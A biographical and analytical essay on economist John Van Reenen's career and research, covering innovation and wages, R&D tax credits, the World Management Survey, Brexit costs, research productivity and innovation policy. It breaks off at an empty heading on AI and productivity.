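# John Van Reenen: the career of an economist, from UCL and the Centre for Economic Performance to MIT, LSE and the Treasury

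## Education and early research on company records, 1985–2003

John Van Reenen (born 1965) is a British economist who studies why some firms and countries are more productive than others. He is the Ronald Coase School Professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), where he directs the Programme on Innovation and Diffusion, a research programme on how new technologies arise and spread. From 2024 to 2026 he chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists in the Treasury who advised Chancellor Rachel Reeves.

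Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. A bakery whose staff go from making 50 loaves an hour to 60 has raised its labour productivity by a fifth. The increase may come just from buying a bigger oven, so economists also calculate total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour. Innovation means introducing a new or better product, or a new way of making an old one, and is one of the main ways a firm gets more out of the same staff and equipment.

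Economists care about this because people can't work ever longer hours, so in the long run a country's wages and public services depend on what each hour produces. Research also poses a policy problem, because a firm that pays for it rarely keeps the whole benefit. Other firms learn from it without paying. This effect, called a knowledge spillover, gives companies a reason to do less research than would be good for the country. It is the usual argument for subsidising research, but it doesn't show whether a given subsidy works.

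### Education and first posts

Van Reenen studied at Queens' College, Cambridge, from 1985 to 1988, taking economics in the first part of his degree and social and political sciences in the second. He then took a master's in industrial relations at LSE (1988–89) and a doctorate in economics at University College London (UCL, 1990–93), according to his CV (Van Reenen 2023). Stephen Machin and Richard Blundell supervised the doctorate, and both soon became his co-authors. The industrial relations degree also influenced his research. Several of his 1990s papers are about trade unions, including two on whether unions affect how much research a company does.

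Van Reenen received his doctorate from UCL in 1993, according to the NBER, an American research network to which he belongs, and *John van Reenen*, his entry in RePEc's online index of economists. Equitable Growth's biography, *John Van Reenen*, mistakenly places the doctorate at LSE.

His first job was as a research fellow at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute in London that studies tax, public spending and household and company behaviour. He worked there from September 1992, before he had finished his doctorate, until February 1999, and founded its programme on productivity and innovation. In 1994 he also joined the economics department at UCL. It is unclear when he became a full professor. His CV and the NBER both list him as a professor throughout 1994–2003, but British economists one year past a doctorate normally start as lecturers, so this may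 be the title he held at the end.

Van Reenen spent 1998–99 as a visiting professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He helped found Polygnostics, a software start-up, and was its chief technology officer from 1999 to 2002. In 2001–02 he was a partner at Lexecon, an economics consultancy. He also advised Downing Street and the Department of Health in these years, and kept his UCL post throughout.

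### Linking company accounts to other records

Much of Van Reenen's early work combined company accounts with a second source, such as a count of each firm's innovations or a history of changes in tax law. The accounts showed sales, profits, jobs and wages, but not who had invented what or how the tax system treated the research behind it.

The research also needed data covering many years. If innovating firms pay better than other firms in a single year, innovation may have raised their wages, or they may always have been better firms in richer industries. A panel, a dataset that follows the same firms or countries over many years, lets the economist give each of them its own baseline (a "fixed effect") and remove the effects of booms and slumps that hit everyone. The economist can then make a narrower comparison, testing whether a firm's wages rose after it innovated, relative to its own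 past and to other firms that year.

Van Reenen used variants of this approach to study profits with Machin and Paul Geroski, market share with Blundell and Rachel Griffith, and jobs in a paper of his own.

### Do workers share in the gains from innovation?

In a simple competitive labour market, a firm pays the going wage however well it is doing, so any profit from an invention goes to the owners. Van Reenen (1996) tested this prediction on a panel of British companies in *The creation and capture of rents*. He had circulated an early version through the IFS in October 1993, the year he finished his doctorate.

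Van Reenen combined a count of major innovations between 1945 and 1983 with companies' accounts and share prices. He found that innovating firms paid higher average wages. A firm's wages tended to fall when its rivals innovated.

The "rents" of the title are earnings above what a firm needs to stay in business. Measuring how far they feed into wages is difficult because a generous pay rise also lowers profits, so comparing profits and wages can hide how much of the rents workers receive. Van Reenen used innovation as an instrument, meaning something that moves rents but should affect wages only through them. He estimated the elasticity of wages with respect to rents at 0.29, so if a firm's rents per worker rise by 10%, wages rise by about 2.9%, or £580 a year for someone on £20,000.

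The result about rivals is the more persuasive of the two, because a rival's invention reduces a firm's profits without obviously changing who works there. The weak point is the use of average wages. Equitable Growth's *Who profits from patents in the United States?* explains that a firm with a new invention may hire more skilled people to develop it, which raises the average wage even if existing employees are paid no more.

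To settle that, researchers need records of individual workers. A later American study, summarised in Microeconomic Insights, used such records and compared firms according to the patent office's decisions on their applications. After a valuable patent, pay rose for existing staff but barely changed for new recruits, so hiring alone can't explain the rise. Inventors and top earners gained more than their colleagues, and the pay gap between men and women widened by about a quarter. In Britain, LSE's *Highly skilled workers are not the only ones* (2020) reported that between 2004 and 2016 the average worker in a non-innovative firm earned about 20% less than a similar worker in the most innovative 5% of firms. The comparison matches workers as closely as the data allow, but it doesn't show that innovation caused the gap.

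### Do tax credits raise research spending?

A research tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on research and development (R&D). Many economists doubted that credits did much, because they thought companies would do about the same research whatever it cost. Hall and Van Reenen (1999), in *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, surveyed the evidence, much of which came from the United States. The effect of a credit is hard to measure within a single country, because everyone gets the credit at once and other changes in the economy that year could also affect R&D spending.

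*Do R&D tax credits work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) compared nine countries instead: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States. Nicholas Bloom was Van Reenen's doctoral student and later his co-author on management. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2000) had already set out the method and results in full in a discussion paper. The data were 165 country-year observations from 1979 to 1997, covering only manufacturing and excluding government-funded research.

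Their first job was to work out what research actually cost a company after tax. They calculated a "user cost", the yearly cost of holding a pound's worth of research:

user cost = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − t) × (r + d)

Here A is the value today of all the tax allowances and credits on a pound of research, t is the corporation tax rate, r is the real interest rate and d is the rate at which the research loses value, which they set at 30% a year for most spending. Suppose the tax rate is 35% and the real interest rate is 10%. If the company can deduct its research in full straight away, A is 0.35, the tax terms cancel out, and the user cost is 40p. A credit worth 10% of spending would raise A to 0.45 and cut the user cost to about 34p, a drop of 15%.

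Next they estimated how research spending, as a share of output, responded to this cost, with a baseline for each country and each year. They used only the variation in cost that came from tax, because interest rates also affect the user cost and rise and fall with the economy. Research spending adjusted slowly. About 85% of any change carried over into the following year, and the immediate elasticity was about 0.14.

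Suppose a country's manufacturers spend £10 billion a year on research and the cost of that research falls permanently by 10%. If output doesn't change, spending rises by about 1.4%, or £140 million, in the first year. In the second year, most of that increase carries over and the lower cost adds another £140 million, bringing the total rise to about £265 million. The rise reaches around £530 million by the fifth year and eventually levels off at roughly £950 million, just under 10%. A government that judged its tax credit after a year or two would see only a fraction of the eventual effect.

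Bloom and colleagues also checked the model against the three largest cost changes in their data. The "naive" forecast in the table uses past research spending and the country and year baselines, but no information about tax.

| Policy change | Change in user cost | Model's forecast for research intensity | Naive forecast | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1985: extra deduction | −49.4% | +12.0% | +8.1% | +10.8% |
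| Canada, 1983: revised credit | +36.7% | −9.6% | +1.2% | −12.1% |
| Spain, 1990: new credit | −24.4% | +6.2% | +2.3% | +19.8% |

The model is more accurate than the naive forecast in every case, most impressively for Canada, where the naive forecast had the wrong sign. But it is badly off for Spain, where research rose three times as much as the model predicted, so something besides the credit probably contributed.

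Leaving out each country in turn keeps the immediate elasticity between 0.12 and 0.17, so the average result doesn't depend on any one country. The evidence for individual countries is much weaker. Higher costs went with less research in seven of the nine, but the link was statistically significant in only three. Two of those three were Britain and Germany, which had no substantial general credit in the period, so their results provide little evidence about how credits work.

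### What the data can prove about cause

Country baselines account for differences that stay constant, such as language, geography or a strong university system, and year baselines account for shocks that hit every country together. Neither helps if a government introduces a tax credit as part of a wider push on science, because the credit's estimated effect will then include the effects of the rest of the package. Conversely, if governments introduce credits when research is unexpectedly weak, the credits will look less effective than they are. Bloom and colleagues got nearly the same result using only the previous year's tax rules, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem.

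They raised two other worries. One was that companies might relabel ordinary spending as research to claim the credit, though this should be limited because the data came from confidential surveys that tax authorities couldn't see. The other, which I think is more serious for any country-level study, was that multinationals can move their laboratories. Research in one country tended to fall when research became cheaper in the foreign country where its companies invested most, so some of the gain from a credit may be another country's loss. They also did not claim that credits were worth having, because that also depends on the cost of running them, the distortions they create and whether a country could benefit from research done elsewhere instead.

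### Later tests of the tax-credit result

Most later estimates are higher. Thomson (2017) used the fact that the same reform affects some industries more than others, because tax systems treat some kinds of research spending differently from others. He found an immediate elasticity of 0.50, more than double the earlier cross-country figures. Chang (2012) accounted for American states choosing their own incentives, and estimated that a 1% increase in incentives raises research by 2%. *Do tax credits stimulate R&D spending?* reports that Bronwyn Hall's 1993 study of American company accounts also found high elasticities, of 1.5 in the short run and 2.7 in the long run. To explain such gaps, Bloom and colleagues had suggested that national totals may be too crude to pick up the full effect, or that company-level studies may overstate it because firms have some control over their tax position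 and what they call research.

What Works Growth's *Innovation* (2015), a review of evaluations, found that tax credits raised research spending in 10 of 17 studies. All three studies that looked at patents or new products found gains, but only one of the three that looked at productivity, jobs or company performance found consistently positive results.

Van Reenen returned to the question with Antoine Dechezleprêtre and three others in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (2023), which compared British firms with each other instead of comparing countries. Britain gave smaller companies more generous tax relief, and a change in the size limit let in some firms that had previously been too big. Firms just below the new limit should be much like firms just above it, except for the tax relief, so a difference that emerges between them is far better evidence of cause than the nine-country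 data. The firms that qualified did more research and took out more patents. This result applies to companies near the limit and does not show how the largest firms respond.

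## Director of the Centre for Economic Performance and the survey of managers, 2003–2016

In 2003 Van Reenen moved from UCL to LSE, where he became a professor of economics and director of the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), which does applied economics research. The centre had opened in 1990 with money from the Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science. Its first director was Richard Layard, an economist known for his work on unemployment. Van Reenen ran the centre until 2016, when he left for MIT and Stephen Machin, one of his doctoral supervisors, succeeded him.

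Van Reenen led a large group of economists but did not run all their research. Times Higher Education reported at his appointment that Machin would be director of research, and that Layard, Machin and Richard Freeman, an American labour economist, would continue to run their own programmes. A committee of 15 people from business, universities and government supervised the centre's work, according to LittleSis' *Centre for Economic Performance, London School of Economics*, which reproduces a Wikipedia article. The centre also trained doctoral students and explained its findings to journalists and officials.

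The Centre for Economic Performance widened its range of subjects in these years. Its *CEP timeline* lists a new unit in 2008 on why some cities and regions prosper and others don't, and another in 2015 on vocational education, both with government funding. Van Reenen co-chaired the LSE Growth Commission, and was a visiting professor at Stanford in 2008–09 and at Harvard in 2013–14. His main project at the centre was a survey of managers.

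### Why survey managers?

In his earlier research, Van Reenen had given each firm its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between firms without explaining them. Even within one narrow industry, some manufacturers produce far more per worker than others, year after year, and better data on equipment, skills and technology explain only part of the gap. Economists often attributed the rest to "managerial quality", but they had no good way to measure it across many firms.

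Van Reenen tried to measure it with Bloom and Raffaella Sadun, another of his former doctoral students. Their World Management Survey uses structured interviews to score the quality of management in firms, hospitals and schools. The Centre for Economic Performance dates the survey to 2002 and credits Bloom, Sadun, Van Reenen, Renata Lemos and Daniela Scur. The team probably grew over time, since only Bloom and Van Reenen wrote the first major article, and Bloom, Genakos and colleagues (2012), in *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, thanked Lemos and Scur for their help but did not list them as authors.

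The scoring system came from the consultancy McKinsey & Company. To avoid any appearance of bias, the economists took no money from the firm and left its clients out of their first sample.

### How the interview works

*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) described the first full round of interviews, which the CEP ran by telephone in the summer of 2004. The interviewers were business school students who received the firms' names and contact details but no financial information. The firms were too small to be widely known. The students' pay depended on how many interviews they completed, so they had little reason to spend time looking a company up.

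Interviewers asked to speak to a plant manager, who would be senior enough to know how the whole factory worked but still involved in its daily running. Getting an interview typically took about six contacts. Interviewers described the study to managers as "a piece of work", because many firms refuse anything that sounds like a survey.

The conversation lasted about 50 minutes, in the manager's own language, and covered 18 practices. Three were about operations on the factory floor, five about monitoring, five about targets and five about incentives such as pay and promotion. The least controversial subjects came first, and questions about promotions and dismissals came near the end.

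For each practice, the interviewer started with an open question, such as "can you tell me how you promote your employees?", because a yes-or-no question about whether the firm promotes people for long service would have hinted at the right answer. The interviewer then asked for recent examples until there was enough detail to score the practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a written guide.

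The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing, so Bloom and Van Reenen call the method "double blind". Stanford's research ethics committee approved the deception of the managers, who received an explanation afterwards.

One of the 18 practices is performance tracking. The interviewer asks what the factory measures, how often, and whether a visitor walking through could tell how it was doing. These are real answers from American firms:

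- **Score 1:** The manager looked at production figures only when he thought output was too low. He had last asked for them about eight months earlier, had them printed for a week until output recovered, and then stopped.
- **Score 3:** The firm put a barcode on every product and tracked it through the factory, but didn't share the information with its workers.
- **Score 5:** Screens beside every production line showed progress towards the day's target. The manager met the workers each morning to discuss it, and even had the canteen napkins stamped with targets they had hit.

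A firm's overall score is the average across all 18 practices. Some interviewers marked more strictly than others, but they averaged more than 50 interviews each, so Bloom and Van Reenen could estimate and remove those differences. They also adjusted for the timing of the call and the manager's rank. Scores were highest for senior managers on Friday mornings and lowest for junior managers on Monday afternoons.

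### What the first 732 firms showed

The sample contained 732 manufacturers with 50 to 10,000 employees in the United States, Germany, France and Britain. About 54% of the firms contacted took part. Those that did were slightly larger than those that refused, but no more productive.

| Country | Firms | Average score | Family is largest shareholder | Family-owned and run by the eldest son | Inheritance tax relief for a typical family firm |
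|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 290 | 3.32 | 10% | 3% | None |
| Germany | 156 | 3.27 | 32% | 3% | 50% |
| France | 135 | 3.11 | 30% | 14% | 33% |
| Britain | 151 | 3.04 | 31% | 15% | 100% |

American firms had the highest average scores and British firms the lowest, but differences between countries account for only about 2% of the variation. More than half is between firms in the same country and industry. France and Britain have low averages mainly because they have more very badly run firms. The comparison is flawed because all the American firms were listed on the stock market, while many of the European ones were not. Bloom and Van Reenen adjusted for this and for firm size, and the ranking changed little.

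A firm a quarter of the way down the management ranking was between 3.2% and 7.5% more productive than one three-quarters of the way down. The lower figure is the fairer one because it adjusts for machinery, materials, the education of the workforce and other differences. When firms were ranked by total factor productivity instead, the gap between the same two points was 32%, so on the lower figure management accounts for about a tenth of it.

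High-scoring firms also had higher profits, faster sales growth and higher stock market values relative to their assets. They were less likely to fail, although this result rests on only eight bankruptcies. The link with productivity was about as strong in France and Germany as in Britain and the United States, which is some evidence against the complaint that the survey favours an American style of management.

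### Competition and eldest sons

Bloom and Van Reenen then asked why so many badly run firms survive. One answer was weak competition. Firms had better management where imports were higher, where the industry's profit margins had been lower, and where managers reported more rivals. Competition might make managers try harder or drive bad firms out of business, but the sample was too small to tell which.

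The other explanation for poor management was inheritance. Family ownership did no harm by itself, and family firms with an outside chief executive scored slightly better than other firms, if anything. Firms that chose the chief executive from the whole family were no worse than average, but those that passed the job to the eldest son scored much lower. Limiting the choice to one person makes a firm less likely to get a talented chief executive, and an eldest son who expects to inherit the company may not work as hard at school.

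Almost 10% of the firms that had few rivals or were run by an eldest son had an average management score of 2 or less, compared with 3% of other firms. Together, the two factors accounted for 57% of the management gap between the United States and France, and 29% of the gap between the United States and Britain.

These are associations, and old-fashioned firms may both choose eldest sons and run their factories badly. Bloom and Van Reenen found the same result after allowing for the age of the firm, its workers and its chief executive, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

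They suggested that eldest-son succession was common in Britain and France because of Norman inheritance customs, with tax relief as a second possible cause. The tax explanation fits Britain well but not Germany, which gave family firms more relief than France yet had far fewer eldest sons in charge.

### From four countries to 35

A second round of the survey in 2006 made the sample almost five times larger, and *What drives good management around the world?* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2007) reported on more than 4,000 firms. By 2021 the survey covered over 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals in 35 countries, according to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021). More than 5,000 researchers had downloaded the data.

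The United States still had the highest average score in manufacturing, followed by countries such as Japan, Sweden and Canada. India and China scored lower, and the African countries in the sample came last, but even the lowest-ranked countries had some very well-run firms. The United States did not rank first for the management of schools.

Each interview costs $300 to $500, mostly because interviewers need training and supervisors listen in to check the scores. To reach more firms, the team worked with the US Census Bureau on a written questionnaire, which went to over 40,000 factories as part of a compulsory survey for 2010. About 85% replied. Written answers are much cheaper to collect, but harder to compare across countries.

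The results outside manufacturing are mostly similar. Hospitals with higher scores have better survival rates, and schools with higher scores have better test results. But Scur and colleagues cite research on government bureaucracies, which finished more engineering projects where officials had more autonomy, but not where they had closer monitoring and stronger incentives. The survey leaves out strategy, pricing, finance and innovation, because experts don't agree on good practice in those areas.

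Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen later estimated that management accounts for about 30% of the differences in total factor productivity between countries. That is a far bigger claim than the one in the 2007 article, and it depends on good management causing high productivity.

### Does good management make firms productive?

A successful firm can afford consultants, training and computer systems, so a high score may be a result of success rather than a cause. Bloom and Van Reenen accepted that their comparison could not rule this out. They pointed out that the bias could also run the other way, because managers of a very profitable firm can relax.

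The scores might also have reflected only the mood of whoever answered the phone. To check, the researchers interviewed 64 of the firms again, with a different interviewer and a different manager, usually at another factory. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the researchers estimated that about a quarter of the variation in firms' average scores was error. So the interviews measure something real about the company. They don't show whether good management makes a firm rich, since a firm that was already rich and had paid for good management would also score well both times.

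Bloom and Van Reenen also tried using competition and eldest-son succession as instruments for management, much as Van Reenen had used innovation in his work on wages. The estimated effect of management became about five times larger. This approach assumes that competition affects productivity only through management, which they called a "very strong" assumption. Competition could easily affect productivity in other ways, for example by pushing firms to develop better products.

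Comparing each firm with its own past helps more, and Scur and colleagues report that they still find the link between management and performance this way too. But a new owner with plenty of money might improve both the management and the machinery in the same year.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on textile manufacturers in India, which Bloom ran with other economists but without Van Reenen. Management consultants gave one group of factories intensive help, teaching them the kinds of practices that the survey measures. The other group received only visits to collect data. The researchers provided the consulting, so firms didn't need to be successful already to get it.

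Productivity rose in the factories that received the help. Scur and colleagues estimated that improving management by one standard deviation (roughly the difference between an average firm and one better managed than five-sixths of the others) raised productivity by about 10%. Several years later, the firms still used about half of the practices they had adopted. They had copied the practices to their other factories, but the practices had not spread to other firms.

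This is strong evidence that better management can raise productivity, at least in firms that start from a low level. It is weaker evidence for the 30% estimate, which extends this claim to whole economies and to firms that already have most of the basic practices.

### The cost of Brexit

The CEP began publishing analyses of Brexit in 2016, the year of the referendum, and Van Reenen was one of the main authors. Swati Dhingra, Van Reenen and four colleagues published the fullest version in 2017 as *The costs and benefits of leaving the EU*. They made two kinds of estimate, both comparing Britain's long-run future outside the EU with its future inside it.

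First they used a model of world trade to estimate how higher trade costs would affect prices and incomes, and subtracted the savings on payments to the EU budget. The average household would lose 1.3% of its income if Britain stayed in the single market, as Norway does, and 2.7% if it traded with the EU under World Trade Organization rules. For a household with an income of £40,000, that is £520 or £1,080 a year.

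The second estimate, based on past evidence of how trade affects national income, was a loss of 6.3% to 9.4% of income per person. It also includes effects on productivity and foreign investment, but it is less reliable because countries that trade more may be richer for other reasons.

Patrick Minford of Cardiff University, a leading member of Economists for Brexit, thought these estimates missed the main benefit of leaving. He argued that Britain could abolish its tariffs on all imports, which would lower prices and raise national income by about 4%. He also rejected the CEP's assumption that countries trade mostly with large economies nearby, which implied that lost European trade would be hard to replace. The CEP economists replied that abolishing tariffs would recover only a small part of the loss, since most tariffs were already low and differences in regulations had become a bigger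 obstacle to trade.

Britain never tried Minford's policy, so his forecast has not been tested directly. Britain left the single market and signed a deal that avoided tariffs but brought in customs checks and other paperwork.

In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Bloom and four other economists estimated the actual cost by comparing Britain with similar economies, and British firms heavily exposed to Brexit with less exposed ones. They concluded that by 2025 Brexit had reduced Britain's GDP by 6% to 8% and business investment by 12% to 18%. The GDP figure is much closer to the CEP's second estimate than to its first. But they attribute the loss to years of uncertainty and lost management time as well as to trade, and it is hard to separate the effects of Brexit from those of the pandemic and the rise in energy prices, which affected some countries more than others.

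Van Reenen also openly opposed Brexit. His CV lists a 2018 blog post titled "Resist, rebel and remain", which called for a second chance to vote.

### Honours

Van Reenen received most of his major honours while running the CEP. In 2009 he shared the Yrjö Jahnsson Award with Fabrizio Zilibotti, a macroeconomist at the University of Zurich. The award is for economists under 45 who have made a significant contribution to the study of economics in Europe, and the University of Oslo describes it as the highest of its kind there. In 2010 he became a fellow of the British Academy, which elects scholars for distinguished research in the humanities and social sciences.

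In 2011 Van Reenen won the Arrow Prize for the year's best paper in health economics. He and Carol Propper had studied English hospitals, which paid nurses similar wages across the country even though other jobs paid much more in some areas than in others. Where other jobs paid well, more patients died after heart attacks, probably because the hospitals there struggled to attract and keep good nurses. In 2014 he won the European Investment Bank Prize for excellence in economic and social research.

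He was made an OBE in the 2017 New Year Honours for services to economics and public policy making. His CV lists it under 2016, probably because the government publishes the list at the end of December. He, Sadun and Bloom won the HBR-McKinsey award for the best article of the year in *Harvard Business Review* with "Why Do We Undervalue Competent Management?" (2017). His CV dates the award to 2017, but the Programme on Innovation and Diffusion's *Professor John Van Reenen* dates it to 2018. One may be using the year of the article and the other the year of the announcement.

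He later won awards for his research on American healthcare (2019) and for a paper in empirical finance (2021). In 2022 the American Economic Association made him an honorary member, a distinction it gives to leading economists from other countries.

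## MIT and the return to LSE: large datasets, new ideas and AI, 2016–2026

Van Reenen moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016 as the Gordon Y. Billard Professor of Management and Economics, a joint post in the economics department and the Sloan School, MIT's business school. In 2020 he returned to LSE, where he took the Ronald Coase chair and became director of the Programme on Innovation and Diffusion (POID). According to POID, he kept a link with MIT as a digital fellow of its Initiative on the Digital Economy. He and Ruveyda Gozen host POID's *Innovation and Diffusion Podcast*, which the Economic and Social Research Council funds.

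In these years he used much larger datasets, including census records of American businesses, tax records of American inventors and administrative data on French companies.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether research still produces as much growth as it used to. Van Reenen wrote the paper with Bloom, the growth theorist Charles Jones and Michael Webb, who was a doctoral student when they circulated the first version in 2017. They started from an equation found in many theories of economic growth:

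growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth that a given amount of research effort yields. Some well-known theories assume it stays constant, which would let a country with a fixed number of researchers keep growing at the same percentage rate for ever. To test this, Bloom and colleagues divided growth rates by the number of researchers and tracked the result over the decades.

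Van Reenen and his colleagues calculated the "number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the research budget could hire. A simple headcount would have been misleading, because laboratories also buy equipment and some scientists are far more productive than others.

Their clearest example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The pace had been fairly steady since the early 1970s, but maintaining it now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had then. Research productivity in chips had fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), The Register's article on the first version of the paper.

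Research productivity also fell in the American economy as a whole, by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2010s, or about 5% a year. This was because the number of researchers rose 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity fell by almost half.

Suppose a million researchers produce growth of 2% a year, and research productivity falls by 5% a year. The next year, the same million produce growth of only 1.9%, and the country needs about 1,053,000 researchers to get back to 2%. It needs 2 million after about 14 years and 4 million after 27. For chips, the number of researchers has to double about every ten years. No country can do this indefinitely with human researchers, because it would run out of people.

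Research productivity can fall across the whole economy even if no single line of research is getting harder. A growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the same research effort may be spread more thinly. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at crop yields, new drugs, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual companies. Research productivity fell in most of these cases too, so the growing number of products can't be the whole explanation.

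### Is it ideas or growth that has become harder to find?

The title depends on a particular definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to 2 billion. Equitable Growth questioned that benchmark in its *Should-Read*. The choice matters a great deal because forty years of Moore's law multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each one adds tens of thousands of times more transistors than before.

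Percentages are still the right unit for judging whether living standards can keep rising by, say, 2% a year. But a fall in growth per researcher doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are having fewer ideas.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested this by counting patents at American firms. They found that patents per unit of research spending had risen on average. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link had stayed fairly steady. But the growth that patents did not explain had declined.

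This is the most serious challenge to the paper's interpretation. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can file more of them for legal reasons without inventing more. But if firms were just filing more worthless patents, the link between patents and productivity should have weakened, and it didn't. Both papers find that the same amount of research now comes with less growth, but their different explanations imply different government policies. The country needs more researchers if ideas are scarcer, but more researchers may not help much if firms have plenty of ideas and are growing slowly for some other reason.

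Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on growth, accepts only half of the paper's conclusion. According to LSE, he said in a lecture there that ideas are "harder to find in each field, but not overall". Each field eventually runs short of easy discoveries, but inventors keep moving to new fields, where they start afresh, according to the announcement of another of his lectures, the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies' *33. Hermann Staudinger Lecture*. He also took up the question in a 2026 Collège de France course and chose it for the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *IFS Annual Lecture* (2026), "Are Ideas Harder to Find, Overall?", scheduled for 12 October.

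The evidence on chips and crops can't refute this, because it covers only existing fields. The figures for the whole economy are harder for Aghion to explain, because they include new fields too. The number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so growth would also have to be 23 times its 1930s rate for research productivity to have stayed the same. Official statistics may miss much of the benefit of new products, but no plausible error is that large. A better explanation would be that something stops good ideas from turning into growth. In his LSE lecture, Aghion blamed Europe's weak growth on barriers to new firms, such as fragmented markets and regulation.

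Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the same Nobel prize, is also more optimistic. Mokyr (2025) argued in his Nobel lecture that science provides "taller and taller ladders" to ideas that used to be out of reach. His argument is about what better scientific tools could do, and it is compatible with a long decline in the past.

The data in the 2020 paper also predate AI systems that do research themselves. If these systems can do the work of researchers, the effective number of researchers could grow much faster than the population, but finishing more research tasks doesn't guarantee more economic growth.

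### Superstar firms and missing inventors

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), Van Reenen and four co-authors used American census data to study why workers were receiving a smaller share of national income. They found that the share of sales paid in wages had not fallen much at the typical firm. Instead, sales had moved towards "superstar" firms, which were highly productive, had a large share of their industry's sales and already paid out a small share of those sales in wages. In the average retail industry, the four biggest firms' share of sales rose from about 15% in 1982 to about 30% in 2012.

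The paper's explanation is that globalisation and new technology help the most productive firms win more customers. Firms may also gain a large market share by buying up rivals or keeping them out, and sales figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes from higher productivity. The distinction matters for policy because breaking up a firm that grew by being more productive could make the economy less productive.

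*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), which Van Reenen wrote with Bell, Chetty and other colleagues, linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children whose parents were in the richest 1% were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in ability, as measured by early maths scores, explained less than a third of the gap between children from richer and poorer families.

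Contact with inventors seems to explain part of the rest. Children who grew up in areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the same technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if they grew up around women, but not men, who invented in it. Better schools or richer neighbourhoods seem unlikely to produce such a specific pattern. The study implies that many talented children never consider becoming inventors, and that the country loses their inventions.

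### Work with Philippe Aghion

Van Reenen and Aghion have written together since at least 2007 and have continued despite their disagreement about ideas. Two of their recent papers study what keeps firms from innovating, the question critics of the 2020 paper also raise.

The first, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), is about French labour law. A French firm takes on several extra legal duties when it reaches 50 employees. For a firm with 48 employees, an invention that brings in more customers also brings it closer to the costs of those duties, so it has less reason to invent. In line with this prediction, the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold, and firms there increase their innovation less than others when demand for their products grows.

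Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen observed the drop near the threshold in the data, but used a model of the economy to estimate that the regulation reduces total innovation in France by about 5.4%. The loss is mainly in small improvements, because an invention big enough to take a firm far past 50 employees is worth making even with the regulation. The estimate does not include any gains to workers from the regulation.

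In a newer paper, *Lost in translation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues studied how a financial crisis affects new technologies. Established firms tend to keep improving the technologies they already know, so young firms do more of the work on new ones. Young firms also find it harder to borrow, so a credit shortage harms new technologies more than old ones.

They tested this on German firms around the 2008 financial crisis. The share of patents for technologies that cut carbon emissions stopped growing after the crisis. They estimate that the setback to young firms accounts for about a fifth of that slowdown, with the rest due to other causes, such as changes in energy prices or climate policy.

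### What should governments do?

Van Reenen's proposals for governments mostly follow from this research. In a 2022 lecture, *Innovation Policies II*, he divided innovation policies into those that raise the demand for research (tax credits and grants) and those that raise the supply of people who can do it (universities, immigration and wider access to careers in invention).

*A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) compared these policies by the strength of the evidence, the likely benefit and how long they take to work. It rated tax credits and direct public funding as most effective in the short run, and training more scientists and engineers as more effective in the long run. Skilled immigration works quickly because the scientists have already trained elsewhere. It gave the worst rating to "patent boxes", which tax income from patents at a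 lower rate. They encourage companies to move profits abroad more than to do new research.

He later put more weight on the supply of researchers. In *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, Van Reenen (2022) warned that subsidies may raise the price of research without producing more of it. Suppose a country has 1,000 scientists on £50,000 each and a subsidy lets companies spend 10% more on them. If no new scientists are available, pay rises to £55,000 and the amount of research stays the same. He concluded that the largest long-run gains would probably come from helping able but disadvantaged children become inventors. That follows naturally from the inventor study, but such a programme would take decades to show results.

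Van Reenen's most ambitious proposal, made in *Can Innovation Policy Restore Inclusive Prosperity in America?*, was a "Grand Innovation Challenge" in which the United States would spend $1 trillion over ten years on tax credits, subsidies and education. The case for spending that much depends on whether public money adds to private research or just replaces it.

Two later papers on American and allied defence research address this. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) found that a 10% increase in publicly funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of US Air Force competition for small firms. Competitions that let firms propose any technology led to more patents and more private investment in the winners, while those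 that specified the technology in advance had no measurable effect.

### AI and Britain's productivity

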